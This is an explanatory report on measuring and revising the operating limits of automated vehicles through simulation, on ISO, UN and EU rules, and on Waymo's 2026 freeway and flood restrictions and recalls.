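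A single edit can also narrow a rule in one place and widen it in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a comparison to "greater than or equal to" while adding upper bounds elsewhere. The kind of solver that already checks for contradictions could detect the widening by searching for a condition that satisfies the new rule but not the old one. If none exists, the edit only narrows the rule. Otherwise the solver returns an example, and engineers can send the edit for a stricter review.

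The kernel-based ODD widens a limit automatically. In the worked example, a successful run at 30 km/h extended the limit to 36 km/h, which included the speed at which the car later failed. Engineers who use the method on driving data could treat speeds above the fastest successful run as a proposal and keep the old limit in force until they have tested the added range.

The test of a widened limit should cover only the added conditions. Suppose engineers raise a speed limit from 30 to 32 km/h and test it at speeds spread evenly from 0 to 32 km/h. One run in 16 takes place above 30 km/h. If the car fails in 10 per cent of those runs and never at lower speeds, its overall failure rate is about 0.6 per cent. The new limit would meet a standard that allows 1 per cent of runs to fail, even though the car fails in one run in ten at the newly allowed speeds.

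## Measuring where a planner's behaviour changes, 2026

Rule editing and kernels both estimate a boundary from whatever runs lie near it. Engineers who plan to raise a limit from 30 to 32 km/h would rather measure what happens between those speeds. In 2026, researchers published two ways to do this. Contour tracing follows the edge of a failing region across a grid of scenario parameters. A failure-boundary profile records how often the car attempts a manoeuvre and how often it succeeds as one condition changes in small steps, with repeated runs at each step.

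### Following the edge cell by cell

*Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries* (2026), a paper from the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, adapts a method that image-processing programs use to outline shapes. A grid of two scenario parameters resembles a picture in which each cell is one run and the failing cells form the shape. For the invented parking car, a grid of five speeds and five pedestrian distances looks like this:

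| Pedestrian steps out at | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.8 m | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 0.6 m | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.4 m | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 0.2 m | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The program first looks for one place where the outcome changes. In the row for 0.6 metres, it could simulate the lowest and highest speeds and find a pass at 0.5 m/s and a failure at 2.5 m/s. The middle speed, 1.5 m/s, passes and 2.0 m/s fails, so the outcome changes between 1.5 and 2.0 m/s.

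It then applies Moore-Neighbour Tracing. It starts at the failing cell at 2.0 m/s and 0.6 metres and checks the eight surrounding cells clockwise, beginning with the passing cell on the left. The cells to the upper left and directly above also pass, but the one to the upper right fails, so the program moves there and repeats the check. Cells outside the grid count as passes. The trace runs down the right side of the grid, along the bottom row and back up the staircase to where it began.

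This takes 19 of the 25 runs. The saving is small because almost every cell of such a coarse grid lies near the edge. Halving the cell size roughly doubles the number of cells along the edge but quadruples the number in the grid, so the method skips a larger share of the runs on finer grids.

The paper tests four variants of the method on 35 search spaces from two traffic scenarios, with the open-source system Autoware driving. The method found the collision boundary by simulating less than 11 per cent of each space, which was nearly ten times faster than simulating every cell and just as accurate. Simulating every cell is a weak baseline, though, because adaptive searches like that of Batsch and colleagues also avoid simulating most of the space.

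Some of the variants start from random scenarios, while others start along the boundary of a reference driver, a formula for how a competent human would react. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) describes one such formula from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. After noticing a hazard, its driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. With the parking car's brakes, this driver would need 3.3 metres to stop from 2.5 m/s, whereas the car needs 0.95 metres. The reference boundary can therefore be far from the system's own, but it can be calculated without running the system.

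### Separate regions, holes and more than two parameters

The tracer returns to its starting cell without detecting failures elsewhere. MathWorks' *Boundary tracing using the Moore Neighbourhood*, a published implementation for images, traces only one region even if the image contains several. It also misses holes inside the region. In a driving test, these holes would be safe conditions surrounded by failing ones. Ghuneim's *Contour Tracing Algorithms* recommends searching for holes separately and tracing each one.

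In driving tests, the same outcome can occur in separate regions. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) contains a grid of two distances in which one row has an outcome at values from 40 to 55 and again at 75, but not from 60 to 70. The rows directly above and below do not contain this outcome, so a tracer that started in one stretch would never reach the other.

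Engineers can reduce this risk by starting from many random cells. If a second failing region covers 1 per cent of the grid, 100 random runs still have a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

The stopping rule matters as well. If two failing areas touch at a single cell, a trace that starts there will return to it after going round only one of them. A guide on ImageProcessingPlace suggests stopping only when the trace enters the starting cell from the same direction as it did at the start.

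The method works only for two parameters. With three, the edge becomes a surface, so no single path leads round it, and each cell has 26 neighbours instead of eight. Engineers can fix all but two parameters and trace several two-dimensional slices, but these would cover little of the nine-parameter space of the 2018 emergency brake. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation of a related technique, which estimates the probability of rare failures.

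### Attempting a passage and completing it

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) test driving agents on "scenario families", in which only one measured factor changes, such as the free width between two obstacles. They built seven driving families in CARLA with 10 to 14 variants each, and ran each variant three times per agent.

Five of the seven tested agents are neural networks that drive from sensor data, so their measured boundaries reflect perception and planning together. The other two, a neural planner called PlanT 2.0 and a rule-based "expert", receive the positions of objects directly.

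For each agent and family, Bulat and colleagues estimate two curves. The commitment curve gives the agent's chance of trying to get through, and the competence curve gives its chance of getting through without touching anything. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the width or another factor, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. At x = x* the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so x* is the boundary. If larger values of x make the passage harder, the sign of the exponent changes.

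Sometimes every run fails at widths up to a certain value, and every run passes from the next tested width upward. The boundary is then the midpoint between those two widths, which form the ends of its interval. If the observed rate never crosses one half, no boundary is reported.

They calculate the interval for a fitted boundary by resampling. If a variant had two passes and one failure, the program draws three results from these at random, with repeats allowed, and might get three passes. It does this for every variant, refits the curve, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting boundaries form the interval. However, resampling a variant with three passes always gives three passes, even though a system that fails in 63 per cent of runs has a 5 per cent chance of passing three in a row. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than these intervals show.

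Bulat and colleagues also certify in advance what the agent should do. The car's body is 1.84 metres wide, and they add 0.23 metres on each side for mirrors and clearance, so they label a corridor passable if it is at least 2.30 metres wide and blocked otherwise. This label does not depend on how any driver performs. In a family with a vending machine at the edge of the lane, the expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, although at least 2.32 metres remained free. If they had used the expert as a reference driver, they would have labelled every variant impossible.

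The researchers also checked the simulated scenes. Of 23 roadside objects, seven passed the geometric checks but then tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulator's physics started. The researchers removed these seven and two others that had failed the geometric checks.

The label makes it possible to score decisions. Decision accuracy is the average of the share of passable variants that the agent passes cleanly and the share of blocked variants in which it stops. An agent that passes 16 of 24 passable runs cleanly and stops in all 12 blocked runs scores (0.67 + 1)/2, or 0.83. An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5.

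### Between two parked cars

In one family of scenarios, two parked cars leave a corridor whose width varies from 3.64 metres down to zero. Eight widths are passable and four are blocked, and each agent has 12 runs at the blocked widths. Bulat and colleagues also tested three trained versions of PlanT 2.0, which the table omits.

| Agent | More likely than not to attempt from | More likely than not to pass cleanly from | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Driving score on blocked widths |
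|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | every width | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | every width | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

The difference between the two boundaries shows how much an agent needs an operating limit. TFv6 stops at nearly the width where it can no longer pass, so a minimum corridor width would prevent few collisions. HiP-AD often attempts corridors between 2.19 and 2.51 metres wide, which it usually cannot pass cleanly. SimLingo and BridgeDrive drive even into a closed corridor, and BridgeDrive pushed one parked car up to 55 metres.

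The last column gives the usual CARLA benchmark score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. An agent can therefore gain more from pushing past an obstacle than it loses for the collision. SimLingo hit the obstacle in all 12 blocked runs and still scored higher than every agent that stopped. BridgeDrive's average was lower, but it scored 54.5 in one run through the closed corridor, while TFv6 stopped in the same variant and scored 39.1.

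The vending-machine family had a similar result. The expert hit the machine in every run but scored 63.5, more than TFv6, BridgeDrive or TF++. TF++ was the only one of the four that ever passed the machine cleanly, but it scored lowest, at 50.8, largely because it stopped in 25 of its 36 runs. A team that learned operating limits from driving scores could therefore allow the conditions in which an agent pushes obstacles aside.

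### Turning across oncoming traffic

Two more families involve a left turn across a lane of oncoming cars. One varies the cars' speed and the other their spacing. For both, a program calculates the time available for crossing as the typical time between two arriving cars minus the time one car occupies the crossing. If cars arrive every 4.0 seconds and each occupies the crossing for 1.2 seconds, the time available is 2.8 seconds.

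A window is "usable" if the car can cross from a standstill, which takes about two seconds. If only a car that is already rolling could cross, the window is "conditional" and does not count towards decision accuracy. In any shorter window, the car should wait. Bulat and colleagues chose to include a half-second safety margin, so crossing may still be physically possible in a window labelled "wait".

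Every agent went in every usable window. Each agent should have waited in another 29 windows. The expert waited in 13 of these, TFv6 in six, BridgeDrive in three and the other learned agents in none. TF++ stopped at every blocked corridor but never waited for a gap, so stopping for parked cars is weak evidence that an agent will wait for moving ones.

The expert crossed cleanly in every usable window, but HiP-AD did not cross cleanly in any of its six windows in the spacing family. When the cars' speed varied, TFv6 collided at long gaps as well as short ones. Its boundary was 2.87 seconds, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, which is too wide to base a limit on.

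Across the three families with both kinds of label, the expert had a decision accuracy of 0.74, TFv6 0.60, TF++ 0.49 and BridgeDrive 0.26. BridgeDrive nevertheless had a higher average driving score than TF++ (71.8 against 59.5). When Bulat and colleagues varied the margin for crossing from zero to one second, the best two and worst two agents stayed the same, but those in the middle changed places.

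### The boundary as a band of probabilities

Bulat and colleagues repeated one CARLA test five times with the same traffic seed, which fixes the simulator's random choices, and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics calculations diverged. Every run would have failed a requirement that forbids collisions, so this example alone does not show that a boundary is blurred.

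Other studies found that repeating a test can change its result between pass and fail. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated random tests in five combinations of simulator and driving system. Between 1 and 74 per cent of the tests passed in some runs and failed in others, and in four of the five combinations the share exceeded 6 per cent for at least one requirement. In one test, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in another, and both runs looked realistic. When the researchers kept the worst result from each repeated test, they found 12 to 888 more failures than with single runs.

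Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each for *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. In 96 scenarios (44 per cent), the number of violations changed between runs. This figure overstates how often the pass/fail verdict changed, because it includes scenarios that failed every time but with different numbers of collisions. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the number of violations changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, but the driving system and scenarios were also different.

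In CARLA, collisions with other vehicles varied much more than collisions with pedestrians or static objects. In one scenario, a car cutting in from the next lane sometimes pulled ahead first and caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one. Osikowicz and colleagues found that in 217 of the 220 scenarios, repeated runs differed within the first three sensor readings. Most of the variation therefore began while the simulator was setting up the scene, and better initialisation might remove much of it.

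Part of the problem is that simulators such as CARLA use game engines, which have to run smoothly but don't have to produce the same result every time. The engine divides its work among several processors, and the order in which they finish can vary. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) found that vehicles and pedestrians in repeated CARLA runs strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average path. The deviation stayed within 1 centimetre if the computer was at most 75 per cent busy and the run ended at the first vehicle collision.

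Such deviations turn a sharp boundary into a band of speeds, within which each speed has a probability of failure instead of a fixed outcome. Random currents had the same effect in Mullins's underwater tests. When a pedestrian steps out 0.80 metres ahead of the hypothetical parking car, the boundary is at 2.23 m/s. If that distance varies by 1 centimetre either way, the boundary moves between 2.21 and 2.25 m/s. If it varies by 59 centimetres, the boundary moves between 0.8 and 3.2 m/s, a range that includes most of the speeds the car drives at.

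A single run is then an unreliable way to label a condition. If the car fails in 10 per cent of runs under some condition, one run has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and ten runs still have a 35 per cent chance of all passing. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. Repetition also removes the advantage of contour tracing, because running 11 per cent of the cells ten times each takes slightly more runs than running every cell once.

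Engineers can hold some sources of variation fixed. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) record the messages that a driving system's modules exchange during a full simulation and feed them to the planning module alone. These replays reliably reproduced all 658 collision failures from the full tests and cut the time to reproduce them by 44 to 78 per cent. They help to attribute a failure to the planner, but they cannot measure how often it would happen, because the recorded traffic never changes. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead runs each test in several simulators, on the assumption that a test's outcome is less likely to change if the simulators give the same result.

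### When one threshold is not enough

The S-shaped curve assumes that a passage becomes steadily easier or harder along the axis, but one family contradicts this. In that family, a vending machine and two waste bins stand at the roadside and reach up to 1.09 metres into the lane, leaving enough room to pass in every variant. TFv6 stopped in 20 of 36 runs, including in variants where nothing reached into the lane. It passed cleanly every time only in the variant where the objects reached furthest.

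A limit such as "no obstacle more than 0.5 metres into the lane" would therefore allow conditions in which TFv6 gets stuck and forbid the one it always managed. Bulat and colleagues suspect it reacts to the cluttered scene rather than the lost space. In another family, they placed 14 objects in the same position, one at a time. TFv6 stopped for the vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but passed the other twelve objects every time.

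With three runs per variant, the success at the deepest variant may be luck. If the 20 stops had been spread at random over the 36 runs, about one of the twelve variants would have had no stops. There is stronger evidence that TFv6's stops do not depend on how far the objects reach. A monotonicity constraint, which would have helped with the parking rules of 2025, would hide this pattern by forcing the risk to rise with depth.

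Whether these stops are failures depends on the requirement. They all pass under the valet parking rule, which forbids only collisions, but standing still for too long is a failure under the rule that Kim and colleagues used for Apollo.

### Remeasuring after a change

Even a clean boundary may apply only to the scene that produced it. SimLingo needed 3.38 metres between the two parked cars, more than any other agent. In another family, with a vending machine on one side and street barriers on the other, it needed 2.44 metres, less than any other agent. HiP-AD had the narrowest boundary of the sensor-based agents between parked cars, at 2.51 metres, and the widest in the other family, at 2.85. A minimum width of 2.6 metres for SimLingo would be enough between the vending machine and the barriers but would lead to collisions with parked cars. Engineers would have to state the type of obstacle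 in the limit or apply the larger width everywhere.

A software update can move the boundary too. Bulat and colleagues demonstrated this with a warehouse robot that drives through gaps between stacks of goods. The simulator they used for the robot, Isaac Sim, repeats runs exactly, so its physics did not cause the changes. They took a released navigation network and trained it further on examples from two of three warehouse families. The table shows the results for the third family, which they kept out of the training:

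| Version | Clean passes in 35 passable runs | Stops in 15 blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 11 | 15 |
| Whole network retrained | 35 | 0 |

The retrained robot passed every gap that was wide enough but drove into every gap that was too narrow. Its decision accuracy, averaged over all three families, rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so a team that looked only at this average would have approved the update. The retrained robot needs a minimum gap limit in this family, while the released robot could have worked without one because it stopped by itself.

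When Bulat and colleagues retrained only the part of the network that chooses the robot's actions, the boundary for clean passes fell from 2.25 to 1.25 metres in one training family and rose from 0.90 to 1.10 metres in the other. Engineers who kept the old limits after such an update would needlessly exclude some conditions in one family and wrongly accept some in the other. But remeasuring is slow. The driving tests for all seven agents took about 220 hours on one graphics processor, even with only three runs per variant.

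### Why one half is too lenient

Bulat and colleagues use the one-half crossing to compare agents. It suits that purpose because a few runs can locate the middle of a steep curve, but it would be dangerous as an operating limit. SimLingo attempts every corridor, so about half of its attempts at its boundary of 3.38 metres end in contact. The boundaries that Batsch and colleagues estimated in 2019 also mark even odds, so they would be dangerous as operating limits too.

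A safe limit lies further along the curve, where corridors are wider. If SimLingo's true curve reaches 90 per cent clean passes at 3.54 metres, the formula gives 99 per cent at 3.71 metres, which is already wider than the widest corridor tested, and 99.99 per cent at 4.05 metres. These figures also assume that the curve keeps its S shape far from the middle, which a few runs per width cannot confirm. Engineers would need to test the proposed limit itself. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 299 clean passes in a row, which would take 30 to 40 hours for a single width at the pace of the driving tests.

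Failure rates may also stay far below one half in dangerous conditions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) simulated four situations at a junction until each had produced at least 1,000 failures. The failure rates ranged from about 1.5 in a million to 7.6 in ten thousand, and the rarest failures took 707 million runs to collect. If a system's failure rate rose from the lowest of these rates to the highest along an axis, the system would become about 500 times more likely to fail, but its profile would contain no boundary.

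A limit needs some distance from the boundary for practical reasons too. Fremont and colleagues warned that conditions that were barely safe in their simulator might be unsafe on the track, because nobody can set up a track test exactly. Similarly, a car on the road measures its speed and the width of a gap with some error. If SimLingo misjudged widths by up to 10 centimetres, a limit of 3.71 metres would have to rise to 3.81 metres to provide the same protection.

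## From a revised limit to a restriction on real vehicles, 2018 to 2026

A limit such as SimLingo's minimum gap of 3.81 metres protects people only if the operator or the car enforces it. Operators can enforce some limits before a trip, for example by taking roads off the map or keeping the fleet parked during a storm. The car must enforce the rest while driving, so it has to sense the condition, detect that the limit is near and reach a safe state in time. A regulator may also have to approve the change.

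### Restricting the ODD while driving

*An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) presents an early design for this. As Colwell explains in the thesis *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, the car stores a representation of its ODD in software and changes it when its capabilities change. The car's response to a fault therefore depends on what still works. Colwell implemented the idea on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle as a proof of concept.

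Suppose a sensor fault reduces the distance at which a car detects obstacles to 20 metres. If the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², it can stop within that distance from speeds up to 10.8 m/s. The program could therefore lower the speed limit to 38 km/h and let the car continue on slower roads.

Colwell's design responds to faults inside the car, but the same software could apply a limit that engineers revised after simulation. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a wider shift from using the ODD as a fixed description to using it for monitoring and fallback decisions during the drive.

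### A visibility limit with its margins

A hypothetical car with the same reaction time and brakes as in the last example drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a wet road. It needs 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 4) = 35.6 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. If the car detects obstacles as soon as they are visible, a simulation would put the boundary at a visibility of 35.6 metres.

A visibility limit of 36 metres would still be dangerous. The visibility sensor averages its readings, so the car travels for two seconds, or 30 metres, before it responds to a change. If it is entering a fog bank where visibility falls by half a metre for every metre driven, it loses 15 metres of visibility before it starts to slow down. The sensor may also overstate visibility by up to 10 metres.

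| Reason | Distance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping from 15 m/s | 35.6 m | 35.6 m |
| Thickening fog during the delay | 15.0 m | 50.6 m |
| Sensor error | 10.0 m | 60.6 m |

The limit should therefore be a reported visibility of 61 metres. Below that, the car starts to brake gently, at 2 m/s². For each metre it travels while braking gently, its emergency stopping distance shrinks by at least 0.57 metres and visibility falls by only 0.5 metres, so the car can stop within the distance it can see throughout the manoeuvre.

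The margin depends heavily on the fog. If visibility falls by one metre for every metre driven, visibility shrinks faster than the stopping distance for most of the manoeuvre. The tightest moment then comes just before the car stops, and the limit has to rise to 97 metres. Engineers need recordings of real fog banks to choose between 61 and 97 metres, because a simulation with constant fog cannot show how quickly visibility changes.

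The allowance for sensor error is also uncertain. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres, about 2.3 per cent of readings will be more than 10 metres too high. Averaging the readings reduces random errors but does not correct a sensor that always reads too high.

These margins needlessly rule out some safe driving. In steady fog with 50 metres of visibility, the car could safely drive at 15 m/s, but the limit forbids it. A joint limit on speed and visibility avoids some of these exclusions. At 10 m/s, the same calculation for the more gradual fog bank gives a minimum visibility of 38 metres, so the car could slow to that speed and continue. Learned runtime monitors account for the time needed to respond through their prediction horizon, but they also depend on how quickly conditions changed in the training runs.

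### Where the border lies and where the car stops

ISO 34503 (2023), an international standard for describing an ODD, sorts conditions into scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain and fog) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the car's own speed). Engineers use these attributes to write the statements that make up an ODD, as in Shakeri's motorway example.

According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), ISO 34503 requires a car that reaches the "ODD border" to start a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive, but the standard does not directly define that border. In the fog example, engineers should put it at a reported 61 metres. If they put it at 36, the car would already see too little by the time it started to slow down.

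A minimal risk manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The teleoperation paper cites Stolte and colleagues, who point out that such a condition is not a safe state if the remaining risk is unacceptable. For example, a car stopped in a motorway lane in thick fog may be hit from behind. If the car needs to reach an exit two kilometres away instead, a warning at 61 metres of visibility comes too late. The operator would have to use a weather forecast to keep the car off that road.

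### A newly found hazard under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a planner that works as designed but brakes too late. It groups scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. When a simulation exposes a new failure, the scenario moves from the unknown to the known hazardous group.

The engineers then assess the risk. If it is unacceptable, they can improve the system, for example with a better sensor or planner, or restrict its use to exclude the hazardous conditions. The standard also allows measures such as handing control to a driver, but a robotaxi has no driver to take over. After the change, the engineers retest the known scenario and look for hazards the change may have introduced. They must also keep watching for unknown hazards after the vehicle's release.

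Restricting a car's use removes the hazard only if the car or its operator can recognise the forbidden conditions. For example, a car that fails in construction zones because it does not recognise them cannot follow a rule to avoid them.

### What UN and EU rules require

The UN's June 2026 vote on automated driving covered two texts. Draft UN Regulation 185 sets out how countries would approve vehicles with automated driving systems. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries party to the agreement six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The other text is a global technical regulation, which countries must adopt into their own law before it binds manufacturers.

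Both drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed tests. Japan's representative explained this at the forum's March session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for its intended use. A manufacturer that revises a limit will therefore largely have to justify its own choice of tests, including the number of held-out runs.

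The UN texts cover several parts of the refinement loop:

- ODD description: Draft guidance explains how manufacturers should define the ODD that the rules require them to describe.
- Simulation: The global regulation requires validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The guidance includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible.
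- Reporting: Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Sidley adds that they must use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. The guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, sets thresholds for the critical events to report.

A 2022 European Union implementing regulation already governs fully automated vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to describe the ODD, and sets the parameters for relevant traffic scenarios and the in-use data that the manufacturer must report. It also has criteria for results from "virtual toolchains", the simulators and connected software used in testing. Authorities consider what the simulation can do, how accurately it matches physical tests, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users are competent and whether it suits the purpose. As the model-car tests showed,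 a simulator might be suitable for testing a planner but not for testing perception.

In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) added an annex with technical specifications for automated valet parking. Approval authorities or their technical services must check each system against these specifications before it receives type approval.

A changed limit may also need fresh approval. Under Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval, the manufacturer must promptly tell the authority about any change to the details in its approval documents. The authority decides whether to amend the existing approval or require a new one, and can ask for further tests. In principle, this applies whether the limit is narrowed or widened. However, an operator can usually stop using part of an approved ODD at once, but must wait for approval before driving outside it.

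The United States has no federal approval of this kind. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). California also requires a permit for driverless operation. Recall filings show how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, changed its operating conditions after failures.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo restricted freeway driving three times in 2026 after its cars entered closed lanes or construction zones. The entries up to June come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA. The autumn incident counts come from a later recall, as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

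| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | A safety committee reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until mitigations are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
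| 16 June | Waymo starts to update the software |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway operations |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California forbids Waymo's driverless cars on its freeways |

Road incidents prompted the April and May restrictions. Waymo attributed the May incidents to cars that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a perception problem and the second a planning problem, but the filing does not break down the incidents by cause.

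The restriction was much broader than the condition that caused the failures. Excluding only construction zones would have required the cars to recognise them reliably, which was part of what they could not do. Waymo could exclude freeways using the map, but this also ruled out many freeway trips without any construction. It could have excluded planned closures the same way, but only those it knew about in advance.

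Waymo lifted the May restriction on the basis of a software update and changes to its operations. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help. Public rides returned later than the June date in the filing. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that they were resuming in Phoenix first.

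The filing contains no test results and no mention of simulation. Waymo may still have simulated the update, since the filing covers the defect, the chronology and the remedy and is not a full record of testing. But readers cannot tell from the filing how many closures the new software handled correctly before Waymo restored freeway driving.

Even a good test could have missed the remaining problem. If the updated cars entered one in every 1,000 closed lanes they encountered, they would still have had a 74 per cent chance of passing the 299-run test. A fleet that encountered 300 closures a day would then have an incident about every three days. The filings do not give the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, so these figures are invented.

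Waymo's cars run similar software, so one confusing row of cones can cause errors in many of them. The seven failures on 18 May may therefore come from only one or two problems, like the near-identical failures that the search studies counted as distinct.

Waymo and California disagreed about what the autumn incidents meant. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes Waymo as calling them "largely isolated incidents". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited "recurring incursions" after earlier corrective measures, as well as a car that tried to pass police vehicles as they slowed traffic. Both descriptions of the closed-lane incidents could be true, since the failure rate may have been low. But the return of these incidents shows that the June remedy was incomplete.

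Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company issued another recall covering 4,488 vehicles and was still working on the remedy in late November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

### One flooded road

In another case, a single incident led to narrower limits. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. It had detected the hazard, so the failure seems to lie in its decision to continue.

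The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. These limits rely on information available before the car reaches the water, so they do not depend on the decision that failed, but they also exclude some roads that turn out to be dry.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the restriction applied to all 3,791 affected vehicles. NHTSA treated the restriction as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final remedy. The May filing does not report a return to the earlier conditions or mention simulation. The only evidence it describes is the road incident.

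### People, software and the decision to reopen

A committee restricted freeway driving after reviewing incidents, and the safety board decided on the recalls. Software then applied the flood restrictions through maps and weather controls. These records don't describe a program at Waymo that revises the limits from traces, or a system that updates learned limits during operation, which Salvi and colleagues had proposed.

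NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier Waymo remedy, a software update meant to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Installing an update on every car is therefore weak evidence that a restriction can be lifted.

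According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the freeway ban will remain until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the driverless system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has given no timeline.

According to Potter, Waymo was still testing on freeways in November with trained specialists behind the wheel, although KQED reported that California's order also covers testing. Where such tests are allowed, they can provide traces from conditions in which the driverless fleet may not operate. Engineers can use these traces to find needless exclusions and to check whether simulated closures resemble real ones. They still have to count every case in which the specialist takes over and rerun it in simulation to estimate what the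 car would have done alone.
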